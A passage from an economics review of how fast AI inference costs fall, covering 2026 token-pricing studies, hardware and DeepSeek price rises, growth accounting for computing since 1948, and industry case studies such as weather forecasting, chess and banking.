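A factor below one means that the price rose, so the software test, with only 13 observations, is compatible with no decline at all.

Gundlach and colleagues use the open-weight models to divide the decline into its causes. Many hosts compete to run these models, so their prices should stay close to cost, and any faster decline among all models probably reflects shrinking profit margins. Dividing the open-weight decline by the improvement in hardware then leaves a remainder, which they attribute to algorithms. With hardware improving 1.3-fold a year, the division looks like this, with shares measured in logarithms:

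| Test | Hardware | Competition | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.3× (16%) | 1.2× (9%) | 3.5× (76%) |
| AIME | 1.3× (11%) | 2.5× (37%) | 3.6× (52%) |

Gundlach and colleagues published slightly lower figures for algorithms, 3.2- and 3.3-fold, because they divide by 1.43. They cite an Epoch AI finding that performance per dollar grows about 30% a year, but treat it as a 30% fall in cost, which is a bigger improvement.

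This choice matters less than the decision to use the price of arithmetic. Bandwidth matters more than arithmetic for generating tokens, and its price has fallen more slowly. But large linked systems have improved at inference by far more than their arithmetic speed suggests. Hardware's true share could therefore be smaller than the table shows, or much larger. As in the studies of training, "algorithms" also includes better data and distillation.

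The algorithm estimate is also statistically uncertain. Its 90% interval is about 1.5- to 7-fold a year on the science test and 1.4- to 8-fold on the mathematics test. If the science-test analysis includes every open-weight model rather than just the best deals, the price falls only 1.2-fold a year, which is no faster than hardware improved. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that developers of the other models were aiming for something else, such as speed. But keeping only the best deals may favour models that happened to do well on that test.

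How fast prices fall also depends on the score. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest range on the science test, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI earlier found a wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score, but it used prices per token, which exaggerates the decline when newer models write more tokens for each answer.

Tadepalli estimated that the cost of running AI falls about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli considered the open-weight estimate the best available measure, but it came from few models over a short period, so the 2.5-fold figure combines it with three estimates based on training.

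### Three price trends from the same market

Zhang and colleagues studied what buyers paid on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of models by changing one line of code. Their data run from February 2024 to October 2026 and yield three very different estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper.

The price of a token from a model of fixed capability, speed and other features fell 71% a year, but the average price buyers paid per token fell only 17%. The listed prices of models already on sale rose about 11% a year when weighted by use, though they fell 14% when every model counted equally. Most of the weighted increase occurred because the developers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, ended low introductory prices.

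These can all be true at once. Suppose everyone uses model A, which costs $10 per million tokens. A year later, A still costs $10, but there are two new models: B, which is exactly as good as A and costs $2.90, and C, which is better and costs $10. Buyers abandon A and use C for 76% of their tokens and B for the other 24%. The price of A hasn't changed, the price of A's level of capability has fallen 71%, and the average price paid has fallen 17%, to $8.30.

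Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. On OpenRouter, list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a paid model was on sale. So when a provider's costs fall, users benefit mostly by moving to a newer model. They move quickly. A leading model typically loses half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period.

A 71% annual fall is a 3.4-fold improvement, slower than the five- to tenfold annual improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found. But Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of completing a test at the best available price, while Zhang and colleagues compared prices per token across the models people used. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch, and its prices don't include the discounts that large companies negotiate.

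Du (2026) looked only at token prices in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* and found that they halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, or fell by 47% and 36% a year. These declines are slower than 71% a year partly because the models in each class also got better.

### Why the bill can still go up

A user's bill is the number of requests, times the tokens per request, times the price per token. Suppose a company sends 100,000 questions a month, each answer takes 1,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $10. It pays $1,000 a month. A year later it could get the same answers for $290. Instead, it chooses a better model that still costs $10 per million tokens and uses 5,000 tokens per question because it reasons before it answers. The answers are now good enough to use in more of the business, so the company asks twice as many questions and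 its monthly bill rises to $10,000.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern among the best models. The cost of running the best available model on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. When the analysis held running costs constant, models improved only about half as fast on the science test. The effect was smaller for mathematics and software, where reinforcement learning may have improved models without making them much more expensive to run.

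Digital Today reports that AI agents use tokens dozens of times faster than ordinary chatbots. This matters more to customers now that some providers have replaced flat fees with charges based on use, as Microsoft did for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. *AI Prices Are Going Up, Up, Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar change for its business customers and also introduced a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If a tokenizer splits the same text into 20% more tokens, the bill rises 20% even if the listed price per token stays the same.

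By March 2026, token prices had fallen while companies' total spending on AI had risen, according to figures from the expense-tracking firm Ramp that Axios cites. This fits the Jevons effect but doesn't prove that the lower prices caused the higher spending.

Responding to the argument that longer reasoning makes AI permanently expensive, Epoch AI points out that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. A particular ability may therefore not stay expensive for long, but a customer who always wants the newest model never gets the lower price.

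### Who paid for the hardware price rises of 2026?

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If a provider paid the new rent and kept its percentage margin, its price per token would have to rise 38%. But if better algorithms cut the cost of providing a given capability by two-thirds each year, they offset a 38% increase in three and a half months. Even if providers passed on the whole increase, the price of a fixed capability might keep falling, though more slowly. Many providers own their chips or signed contracts before rents rose, so their costs rose less.

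Several companies raised their prices. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory known for low prices, cut the price of its V4 model by 75% in May 2026 but in June announced a surcharge for busy hours, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). In August, it raised the price of a million output tokens from V4 Pro from $0.87 to $3.96 at busy times and $1.98 at other times, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026).

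At busy times, the price of input that the model had already processed and stored rose 12-fold, compared with threefold for new input and 4.5-fold for output, Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek不再白菜价*. A typical coding-agent request has 142,000 tokens of input, 95% of them stored, and 444 tokens of output. Its total cost would rise 4.3-fold, and stored input's share of the cost would grow from 12% to 35%.

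A 38% increase in rent can't explain a fourfold increase in price. For V4 Pro, most of the rise reversed the discount in May. The price changes that Zhang and colleagues recorded put the model's price about 10% below its level before that discount. DeepSeek said the change was meant to allocate resources more sensibly. A chip costs its owner nearly the same at night as during the day, so a price that halves outside busy hours mainly reflects demand for a limited number of chips. DeepSeek was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to show better profits.

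Other price increases are just as hard to trace to hardware. OpenAI doubled its token prices with GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash cost three to six times as much as its predecessor, according to Digital Today. But these were new models, so customers were paying for a different product. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, raised its prices 83% in early 2026 and then announced a further 8% for its latest models. JP Morgan research cited by Fast Company Middle East attributes this to growing demand. Alibaba's cloud business made the most explicit link to hardware, blaming AI-related hardware costs when it raised some prices by up to 34%, according to Best Practice AI's *How are cloud providers structuring AI infrastructure pricing*. Those increases covered computing, storage and software services, so they are weak evidence about the price of AI answers in particular.

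There is better evidence that providers absorbed some of the cost. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned about 40 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter. Sacra, a research firm, reports that Anthropic blamed the resulting fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute that cost more than usual.

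Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute that quarter, which implies revenue of about $17 billion. At the previous quarter's ratio, it would have spent about $8.2 billion to earn the same revenue. The extra $1.7 billion, a tenth of its revenue, came out of Anthropic's margin. Some of it may have paid for additional training and research, which the compute figure includes. Anthropic could absorb the cost more easily than most, because its revenue per dollar of compute was still about four times its early 2025 level.

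## What growth accounting says about cheaper computing and productivity

Cheaper computing can help people produce more per hour of work, with or without AI. Economists estimate this effect with growth accounting, which divides growth in output among labour, several kinds of capital and a remainder called total factor productivity (TFP).

### How the method works

Suppose computers earn $5 of every $100 of income in an economy. Firms keep buying computers as long as each new one earns more than it costs, so the last one they buy should just pay for itself. If firms then use 1% more computers, these cost 5 cents more and produce about 5 cents of additional output, or 0.05% of the total. The income share therefore shows how strongly output responds to an input, and adding up all the inputs gives:

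growth in output = Σ (income share of each input × growth of that input) + growth in TFP

The income shares add up to one. Subtracting growth in hours worked from both sides gives growth in output per hour, or labour productivity:

growth in labour productivity = Σ (income share of each type of capital × growth of that capital per hour worked) + effect of a more skilled workforce + growth in TFP

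Economists call growth in capital per hour worked capital deepening. If computing capital earns 5% of income and grows 12 percentage points a year faster than hours worked, it adds 5% × 12, or 0.6 percentage points, to annual labour productivity growth. If labour productivity grows 2% a year, computing capital accounts for 30% of that growth.

TFP growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of measured inputs, so it includes better technology and management but also any measurement errors. The method also assumes that firms buy the right number of computers. If they waste money on computers, the method attributes too much output growth to computers and understates TFP growth by the same amount.

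Most firms own their computers, so nobody can look up what the machines earn. Economists estimate the rent that an owner would need to charge:

income share = (net return + depreciation + yearly fall in price) × value of computers ÷ total income

*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) puts the net return on personal computers in 1997 at about 4%, their depreciation at 30% and their fall in price at 34%. A $1,000 computer therefore had to earn about $680 in a year, $640 of which only offset its loss of value.

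### Making computers and using them

Falling computer prices appear in the accounts in two places. One is TFP in the industries that make hardware. If chip prices fall 30% a year while the makers' wages and other costs stay the same, the makers must be getting more chips out of the same inputs, or they would soon go bankrupt. Economists can therefore estimate an industry's TFP growth from its prices. They multiply that growth by the industry's sales as a share of the economy's output to get the industry's contribution to TFP growth in the whole economy. Oliner and Sichel estimated that American semiconductor makers' TFP grew 45% a year from 1996 to 1999. Their sales equalled only 0.9% of business output, but they still contributed about 0.4 percentage points a year (0.9% × 45).

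The gains from cheaper hardware also appear as capital deepening in the industries that buy it. If a shop buys more computers because their price has fallen, and its sales rise by just enough to pay for them, its total factor productivity (TFP) stays the same. TFP rises in these industries only if the computers add more to output than they cost.

Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits, which would make them look more efficient than they are. Oliner and Sichel checked this for Intel, the largest chip maker at the time, and found that its profit margin rose from 20% in 1990–95 to 25% in 1996–99. The opposite problem arose in 2026, when memory prices rose about fourfold while the cost of making each bit kept falling. In an estimate based only on prices, the memory makers' higher profits would look like a collapse in their efficiency.

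### The American record from 1948 to 2012

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, argued that this was unsurprising. Computer hardware made up only about 2% of the value of business equipment and buildings even in 1992, so it had added just 0.16 percentage points a year to output growth since 1970. The contribution was smaller after subtracting the cost of replacing computers as they lost value. Including software and computer staff roughly doubled the contribution.

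The 2% figure uses each year's prices. In 1987 prices, computers made up 17.8% of business investment in 1993, but they accounted for only 7.6% of what firms spent that year. Computer prices had fallen so much by 1993 that using 1987 prices greatly overstated computers' share. An earlier base year would have overstated it even more.

Labour productivity growth then rose from 1.61% a year in 1991–95 to 2.66% in 1996–99, according to a 2000 paper by Oliner and Sichel. They attributed 0.46 percentage points of the increase to the use of information technology (IT), meaning hardware, software and communications equipment, and 0.26 points to more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them. Together these explain about two thirds of the increase. The economist Robert Gordon thought much of the increase was a temporary effect of the economic boom, and Oliner and Sichel didn't try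 to separate temporary gains from lasting ones.

Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, reached a similar result with a broader definition of the economy that includes households and government. Relative to wages and other input prices, computer prices fell about 16% a year in the early 1990s and 29% a year from 1995 to 1999. Jorgenson attributed the faster decline to chip makers' shift from a three-year to a two-year product cycle, and warned that the faster pace might not last.

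In Jorgenson's data, the cost of using a given amount of computing fell 28-fold between 1980 and 1999, yet computers' share of national income nearly tripled, from 0.6% to 1.6%, because buyers responded by using much more computing. If they had responded less, the share would have shrunk, and each further price decline would have added less to growth. But lower prices don't explain all the growth in IT capital. From 1995 to 1999, the amount of software in use grew about 16% a year while its measured price fell only 2% a year.

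*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) finds that IT's boost to productivity growth faded after 2004. The table compares its results with Jorgenson's. The middle columns are in percentage points a year, and the last column shows the two contributions' combined share of labour productivity growth.

| Study and period | Labour productivity growth | From using IT | From making IT | IT's share |
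|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jorgenson, 1948–73 | 2.82% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 7% |
| Jorgenson, 1973–90 | 1.26% | 0.35 | 0.19 | 43% |
| Jorgenson, 1990–95 | 1.19% | 0.43 | 0.25 | 57% |
| Jorgenson, 1995–99 | 2.11% | 0.89 | 0.50 | 66% |
| Byrne and colleagues, 1974–95 | 1.56% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 49% |
| Byrne and colleagues, 1995–2004 | 3.06% | 0.78 | 0.72 | 49% |
| Byrne and colleagues, 2004–12 | 1.56% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 41% |

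Byrne and colleagues estimate that IT's contribution to productivity growth nearly doubled after 1995, but its share of that growth stayed at 49% because total factor productivity also grew faster in the rest of the economy. Both slowed after 2004, and the fall in IT's contribution accounted for 0.86 percentage points of the 1.5-point slowdown in productivity growth.

Part of that fall came from factories moving abroad. By 2012, the share of American business output from making computers, communications equipment and chips was more than 70% below its 2000 peak. When a chip factory moves to Taiwan, its TFP growth is no longer counted in the American accounts, although American firms can still buy the cheaper chips.

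These estimates are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Oliner and Sichel estimated that the use of hardware alone added 0.58 points a year to growth in 1996–98. They compared this with 0.82 from Karl Whelan, who assumed that old computers stay fully productive until firms discard them, and 0.36 from Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh. Because Michael Kiley assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's work, he estimated that they had reduced growth by 0.27 points a year from 1985 to 1998. Oliner and Sichel thought he exaggerated the disruption. In his model, it largely ends when the investment boom does, but old computer systems also need a lot of support.

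Forecasts based on growth accounting have done poorly. In 2013, Byrne and colleagues expected labour productivity to grow about 1.8% a year, but it grew just over half a percent a year between 2010 and 2015.

### The accounts for 1997 to 2024

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish joint growth accounts for the whole economy. The latest edition (BEA 2026) runs to 2024. The table shows contributions to growth in total output, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the output-per-hour figures above.

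| Source of growth | 1997–2021 | 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Communications equipment | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Software | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| All other capital | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Labour | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Growth in output, per year | 2.28% | 2.68% |

Over the whole period, the use of computer hardware accounted for about 5% of economic growth. Its contribution fell by more than two thirds after 2021, even as AI chips improved quickly. Firms' move to cloud computing can't explain the fall, because the accounts cover the cloud companies' machines too. However, the period after 2021 covers only three years, includes the recovery from the pandemic, and ends before the largest investments in AI data centres.

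The makers of computers and electronics contributed more than the use of hardware did. They accounted for about a quarter of yearly TFP growth between 1997 and 2024 (0.17 of 0.65 percentage points), though they produced only 1.5% of the economy's value added. Their contribution may also have weakened. All manufacturing together added 0.25 points a year to TFP growth until 2021 and then subtracted 0.05, so any later gains at computer makers were too small to offset losses at other manufacturers.

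### Did official prices miss progress in chips?

All these results depend on price indexes. If a firm spends the same amount on computers two years in a row and the index falls 20%, statisticians record a 25% increase in the quantity of computing it bought. But if the true price fell 40%, the quantity rose 67%.

The official American index for chips follows the price of each model over time. Suppose a processor sells for $300 and a new one, twice as fast, comes out at the same price. If the maker cuts the old one to $150, the index falls by half. If the maker leaves the old one's list price at $300 until people stop buying it, the index does not change, even though a dollar now buys twice as much computing.

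Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that the official index became inaccurate in this way in the 2000s, when Intel largely stopped cutting the list prices of its older processors. They instead used a hedonic index, which estimates statistically how a chip's price depends on its performance. From 2009 to 2013, their preferred index fell 42% a year, compared with 6% for the official one. Over four years, these rates reduce the price of a given amount of performance by 89% and 22%, respectively.

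A faster fall in computer prices changes where productivity growth appears much more than it changes the total. Suppose computer makers account for 1% of American output and sell everything to American firms, and that the income from those firms' computers is 1% of national income. Statisticians discover that computer prices fell so fast that production and the stock of computers both grew 10 percentage points a year faster than they had estimated. The first revision adds 0.1 points to economic growth and the second adds 0.1 points to capital deepening, so total factor productivity (TFP) growth for the whole economy doesn't change. But the computer makers' contribution to it is 0.1 points higher, so TFP growth in the rest of the economy must have been 0.1 points lower than estimated.

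If firms import the computers, the revision raises investment and imports equally, so output doesn't change. Capital deepening still rises by 0.1 points, and total TFP growth falls by the same amount.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found the same pattern in *Prices of High-tech Products, Mismeasurement, and Pace of Innovation* when they corrected high-tech prices in their growth accounts. The correction raised estimated TFP growth in high-tech industries and lowered it elsewhere, but had only a modest effect on the total, so it doesn't explain the productivity slowdown. Two other studies, one using a completely different method, had already reached that conclusion.

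A rough calculation shows that the productivity slowdown after 2004 is too large to be explained by undermeasured growth in the industries that make IT. Those industries never accounted for as much as 7% of American business output. To create an apparent slowdown of 1.5 percentage points a year, the statistics would have had to understate these industries' growth by more than 21 points a year, in both software and hardware, with no similar error before 2004.

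Software prices are even harder to measure than chip prices. According to Jorgenson's *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the BEA's price index for programs that firms write for themselves or commission was a weighted average of programmers' wages (75%) and packaged software prices (25%). The wage part assumes that programmers never become more productive, so such an index could miss much of the gain from AI systems that write code.

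### AI investment as spending

AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP) before it makes anyone more productive, because building data centres counts as investment. But GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. Suppose an American company buys $100 million of servers from Mexico and pays American builders $30 million to house them. Investment rises by $130 million and imports by $100 million, so GDP rises by $30 million.

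Ignoring imports makes the AI boom look much more important for American growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025. Investment in computers grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, subtracted technology imports. This reduced the contribution of technology investment to GDP growth in the first quarter from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points.

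Carpinelli and colleagues put technology investment's total contribution at around 20% of GDP growth over the three quarters, although their rounded figures imply about 15%. Consumer spending contributed about four times as much. But technology investment was only about 4% of GDP, so its share of growth was far larger than its share of the economy.

The deduction for imports is imprecise. Some imported computers are laptops for consumers, and subtracting them from business investment makes the estimated contribution too small. American companies such as NVIDIA also design chips made abroad, and the accounts may not record all of the resulting profits as American exports. But the investment figures include ordinary office software and computers unrelated to AI.

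Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) tried to correct for consumer imports in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* by counting only part of the trade in computers, based on the share of capital goods in imports of capital and consumer goods. If the country imports $900 billion of capital goods and $600 billion of consumer goods, for example, they count 60% of computer imports. This is crude because the same percentage applies whether imports of servers or laptops surge. They find that software, data centres, power facilities and computers contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, but the contribution varied a lot between quarters as imports rose and fell.

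Investment has to keep rising to keep adding to GDP growth. A company that spends $100 billion on data centres every year raises growth only in the year it starts. Real GDP growth also excludes price increases, so the part of 2026 spending that covered higher memory prices doesn't count.

### AI as a source of productivity

Once a data centre is running, it can add to GDP through the services it sells. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 GB200 chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and $0.2 million a year to run. The rack would rent for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at the prices large cloud companies advertise. They conclude that a fully used data centre earns back its installation cost in about a year, so its yearly sales could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment did.

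Those rents are $10 to $16 per chip per hour, though large customers usually negotiate discounts. At half the lower price, the rack would take about a year and a half to pay for itself.

Not all of these sales add to GDP, either. A consumer's chatbot subscription does, and so does the computing a laboratory uses to train a model, which counts as investment in research. But if a law firm pays $1 million for AI services, statisticians subtract that cost from the firm's contribution to GDP. GDP rises only if the service helps the firm produce more or frees its staff to produce something elsewhere.

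Even profitable data centres may add little to total factor productivity (TFP). If a data centre earns just enough to cover the cost of its chips, growth accounting attributes its output to capital. Most of that output may also go towards replacing chips as they lose value, as it did with personal computers in 1997.

The evidence for a wider productivity gain is weak so far. In the BEA's accounts, nine of the 11 industries that use AI most had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024. The BEA doesn't claim AI caused this, and many of these industries, such as software publishing and computer systems design, depended heavily on technology long before chatbots. Soto and colleagues also find faster labour productivity growth in sectors whose work is more exposed to AI, such as information and finance, but the differences between sectors have been fairly consistent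 over time. If AI were the cause, those differences should have grown as more firms adopted it.

It may be too early to see AI's effect on productivity. Most firms that use AI still use it lightly, and earlier technologies took years to affect productivity. Experiments find that AI helps people finish particular tasks faster, but a firm gains little if a programmer writes code 10% faster and the code then waits for review.

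Some gains may also be missing from the statistics. Suppose a translation agency uses AI to translate twice as many pages and halves its price per page. Its revenue stays the same, so unless the price index reflects the lower price, statisticians record no increase in output.

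## How cheaper computing changed particular industries

National averages combine industries that gained a great deal from cheaper computing with others that gained little. Industries also benefited in different ways. A weather service can use more computation directly to improve its forecasts, while a bank benefits only after it changes how its staff work.

### More calculation, better results

Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how heat, wind and moisture move between them. Smaller boxes capture more detail, but halving their length, width and height takes eight times as many boxes and about eight times the calculation. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates how far extra calculation has improved results in weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, with chess and Go for comparison.

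One study compared the computing power of NOAA, the American weather agency, with the errors in its temperature forecasts. The average error in forecasts made three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, which biologists want to predict. Research teams enter their predictions in a regular contest, which scores each one from 0 to 100. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the contest but found usable figures on computing power for only five programs.

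Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and calculate from the echoes where oil might be. The estimate for oil covers only BP's exploratory offshore wells, because the data for three other companies were too sparse or looked wrong. It also adjusts for a decline of 14 percentage points a year in BP's success rate, which Thompson and colleagues attribute to the easiest oil running out.

| Field | Observations | Gain with ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Yearly growth in computing power |
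|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 145% |
| BP's offshore drilling | 33 | success rate 43 points higher | 85% | 70% |

In each field, steady gains take exponential growth in computing power. Each additional degree of accuracy in the three-day forecast takes about a thousand times as much computing power, which is about 17 years of growth at NOAA's rate. Chess shows why the returns shrink so fast. If each player has ten possible moves, a program has to consider 10,000 sequences to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead.

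Thompson and colleagues didn't have enough cost data to say how much of the growth in computing power in the three practical fields came from falling prices. The long-run trend for ordinary processors, about 35% more computing per dollar each year, gives a rough idea. At that rate, cheaper hardware accounts for about 73% of the growth in NOAA's computing power and 57% of BP's, measured on a logarithmic scale. The share for AI training is only about 22%. Weather services can't triple their budgets every year as AI laboratories did, so they would suffer more if hardware stopped getting cheaper.

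### How much of the credit belongs to computing power?

The shares in the table are probably too high. As with AI models, other things improved while computing power grew, so a regression that includes only computing power also counts the effects of better satellites or software as effects of computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their shares include the effects of changes in algorithms that programmers needed to use the extra power.

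Better software has made chess programs much stronger, even on the same hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue used far more computing power to reach that level a few years after 1994. The estimate that factors other than computing power account for only 12% of the progress in chess therefore seems too low.

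An appendix to the study reports a stricter test, which checks whether performance improved more between consecutive observations when computing power also grew more, so a shared upward trend alone does not count as evidence.

| Field | Gain with ten times the computing power, original method | Gain, stricter test | Share of variation explained, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 93 | 3% |
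| Go | 246 Elo points | 209 | 24% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F | 0.21°F | 37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 7.5 | 95% |
| BP's offshore drilling | 43 points | 22 | 18% |

In the stricter test, the effect on temperature forecasts four to seven days ahead is not statistically significant. The test may be too strict, because programmers need time to take advantage of a new computer. Random variation also affects small changes more than long trends, so the estimated gains are more informative than the shares in the last column.

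Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year. Growth in computing power accounts for about 90% of that gain under the original estimate and about 35% under the stricter one. Grace's 2013 survey attributed roughly half of the progress in chess to hardware, which falls between the two. For three-day weather forecasts, the same calculation puts computing power's share of the improvement at about 95% under the original estimate and about 60% under the stricter one.

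The protein result needs more caution, because the five programs include DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, which introduced new methods as well as using more computing power. The team behind Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, isolated the effect of computing power by giving the same method more of it. A tenfold increase improved results by only 3% on the hardest proteins, the kind in the main analysis. Better methods probably account for much of the remaining improvement.

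The estimates for BP can't be taken literally. Its computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, that growth should have raised its success rate by 228 points, while the downward trend should have lowered it by 294. A success rate can't move by more than 100 points. The two estimates fit the data only because they largely cancel out, so a small error in one would change the other a lot.

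Thompson and colleagues defend their causal claim with evidence from outside the regressions. NOAA can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and check whether the forecast improves, and it uses such tests when requesting money for new computers. The owners of these systems have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them. This is convincing evidence that more computing power helps, but it doesn't establish that computing power caused 94% of the improvement.

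### Electronics small enough to fit

Engineers made chips cheaper largely by making transistors smaller, and small size is useful in itself. A carmaker can't put a 5,500-pound supercomputer in a 4,000-pound car at any price, but a two-pound control unit fits. *Moore's Law and Economic Growth* (Azar, 2021) estimates how much this reduction in size raised productivity.

In Azar's model, each product has a maximum weight, and a manufacturer can use any combination of components that stays below it. Suppose a machine has room for 10 pounds of electronics and there are three components to choose from. If each weighs 8 pounds, the manufacturer can use only one of them, which leaves three options. If each weighs 3 pounds, there are seven, because any two or all three also fit. Every combination has a random level of productivity and the manufacturer picks the best, so a longer list of options tends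 to contain a better one. The expected growth in productivity is:

growth in productivity = (1/κ) × growth in the logarithm of the number of possible combinations

The constant κ describes how much the combinations differ in quality. When κ is large, even the best combinations are only slightly better than the others, and additional options add little.

Azar took product weights from shipping records for American imports. For each industry that makes machines, Azar set the weight limit at the weight of its heaviest recorded product. Service industries don't appear in these records, so Azar gave them a limit of 30 pounds, about what a worker could carry comfortably all day. Azar then estimated how heavy computers and other electronics would have been in earlier years by doubling the weight of their chips for every 18 months back to 1960. With these estimates, Azar counted the combinations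 that each industry could have used in each year.

Azar compares these counts with productivity data and finds that a 1% increase in combinations raises an industry's productivity by about 0.004%. The number of combinations grew so much that smaller electronics added 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth between 1960 and 2019, or 12% to 19% of TFP growth. The higher figures include the benefit to industries that buy the improved machines.

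Factories were the first to gain new uses for electronics, because industrial machines were big enough to hold the bulky electronics of the 1970s. Service industries gained most of their new uses in the late 1990s. In *Computer Saturation and the Productivity Slowdown*, Azar (2022) argues that the effect of these new uses on productivity nearly disappeared after the mid-2000s, because electronics already fitted almost everywhere.

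The range of 12% to 19% understates the uncertainty. It reflects two assumptions about how gains spread between industries but leaves out statistical error, and the standard error of the 0.004% figure is about half the figure itself. Among manufacturers alone, Azar finds no significant effect after 1990. In the model, the 30-pound limit partly determines when service industries start to benefit. Azar tries to isolate the effect of size, but chips became faster and software improved in the same years, so the regression may attribute some of the benefits of those changes to lighter components.

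### Banks and mainframes

Banks had bought many computers by the 1980s, but economists had no good measure of what a bank produces. Bresnahan (1986), in *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance*, instead looked at what financial companies were willing to pay for mainframes, the large central computers of the time.

Suppose a bank would pay $5 million for its first computer, $3 million for a second and $1 million for a third. When computers cost $5 million, it buys one, which is worth exactly what the bank pays for it. When the price falls to $1 million, it buys three. They are worth $9 million to the bank and cost it $3 million, so the lower price creates a gain of $6 million. Economists can estimate such gains from how purchases respond to prices, without measuring the bank's output. If banks compete strongly, they pass most of the gain on to their customers, and that part never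 appears in the banks' profits.

Bresnahan found a very large gain that computer makers didn't capture. A later review, *Information Technology, Productivity, and Trade Implications* (Wildman, 1992), puts the benefit to consumers at five times what the financial companies spent on the technology.

Wildman doubts that the method works for most industries. The method assumes that a company's computers don't help its rivals. If competitors learn from each other's systems, the true benefit could be larger than the estimate. The method also works poorly for systems with a large fixed cost, such as a database that serves every customer. In an industry where each additional unit costs the same to produce, perfect competition would push prices too low for companies to recover the fixed cost. The fivefold figure is therefore evidence that financial customers gained a lot, but applying it to other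 industries would be unwise.

### Why firms took so long to benefit

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg later developed the idea of a general-purpose technology, which spreads to many industries, keeps improving, and makes it worthwhile for its users to invent things of their own. Electricity and computers are standard examples. Cheaper computers encourage firms to write new software, and better software encourages them to buy more computers. But the benefits can take a long time to appear, because a firm has to find good uses for the technology and then reorganise its work around them.

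Firms had modern computers well before economists could find clear gains in productivity, so slow purchases of hardware don't explain the delay. *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* examines mainframes between 1968 and 1983 and finds that the average machine in use was never more than six or seven years behind the best available.

A new computer may change little if clerks keep filling in the same forms. To benefit, a bank might have to redesign its procedures, train its staff and close departments. Suppose a firm that normally produces $100 million of output a year moves 5% of its staff from serving customers to redesigning its systems. Its measured output drops to $95 million, and its productivity appears to fall 5%, because statisticians don't count the new procedures as output. A few years later, the same staff and equipment produce $110 million. Productivity appears to have jumped,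 although part of the increase is the return on the earlier, uncounted work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this fall and rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve.

The J-curve is plausible but hard to test, because it relies on investment that nobody measures. Its supporters can also use it to excuse almost any disappointing technology by saying that the gains are still to come. *The Productivity of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1991), a review of more than 150 articles, treats delay as only one of four possible explanations for the weak evidence of gains from computers. The others are measurement errors, bad management, and computers helping firms take business from each other without increasing total output.

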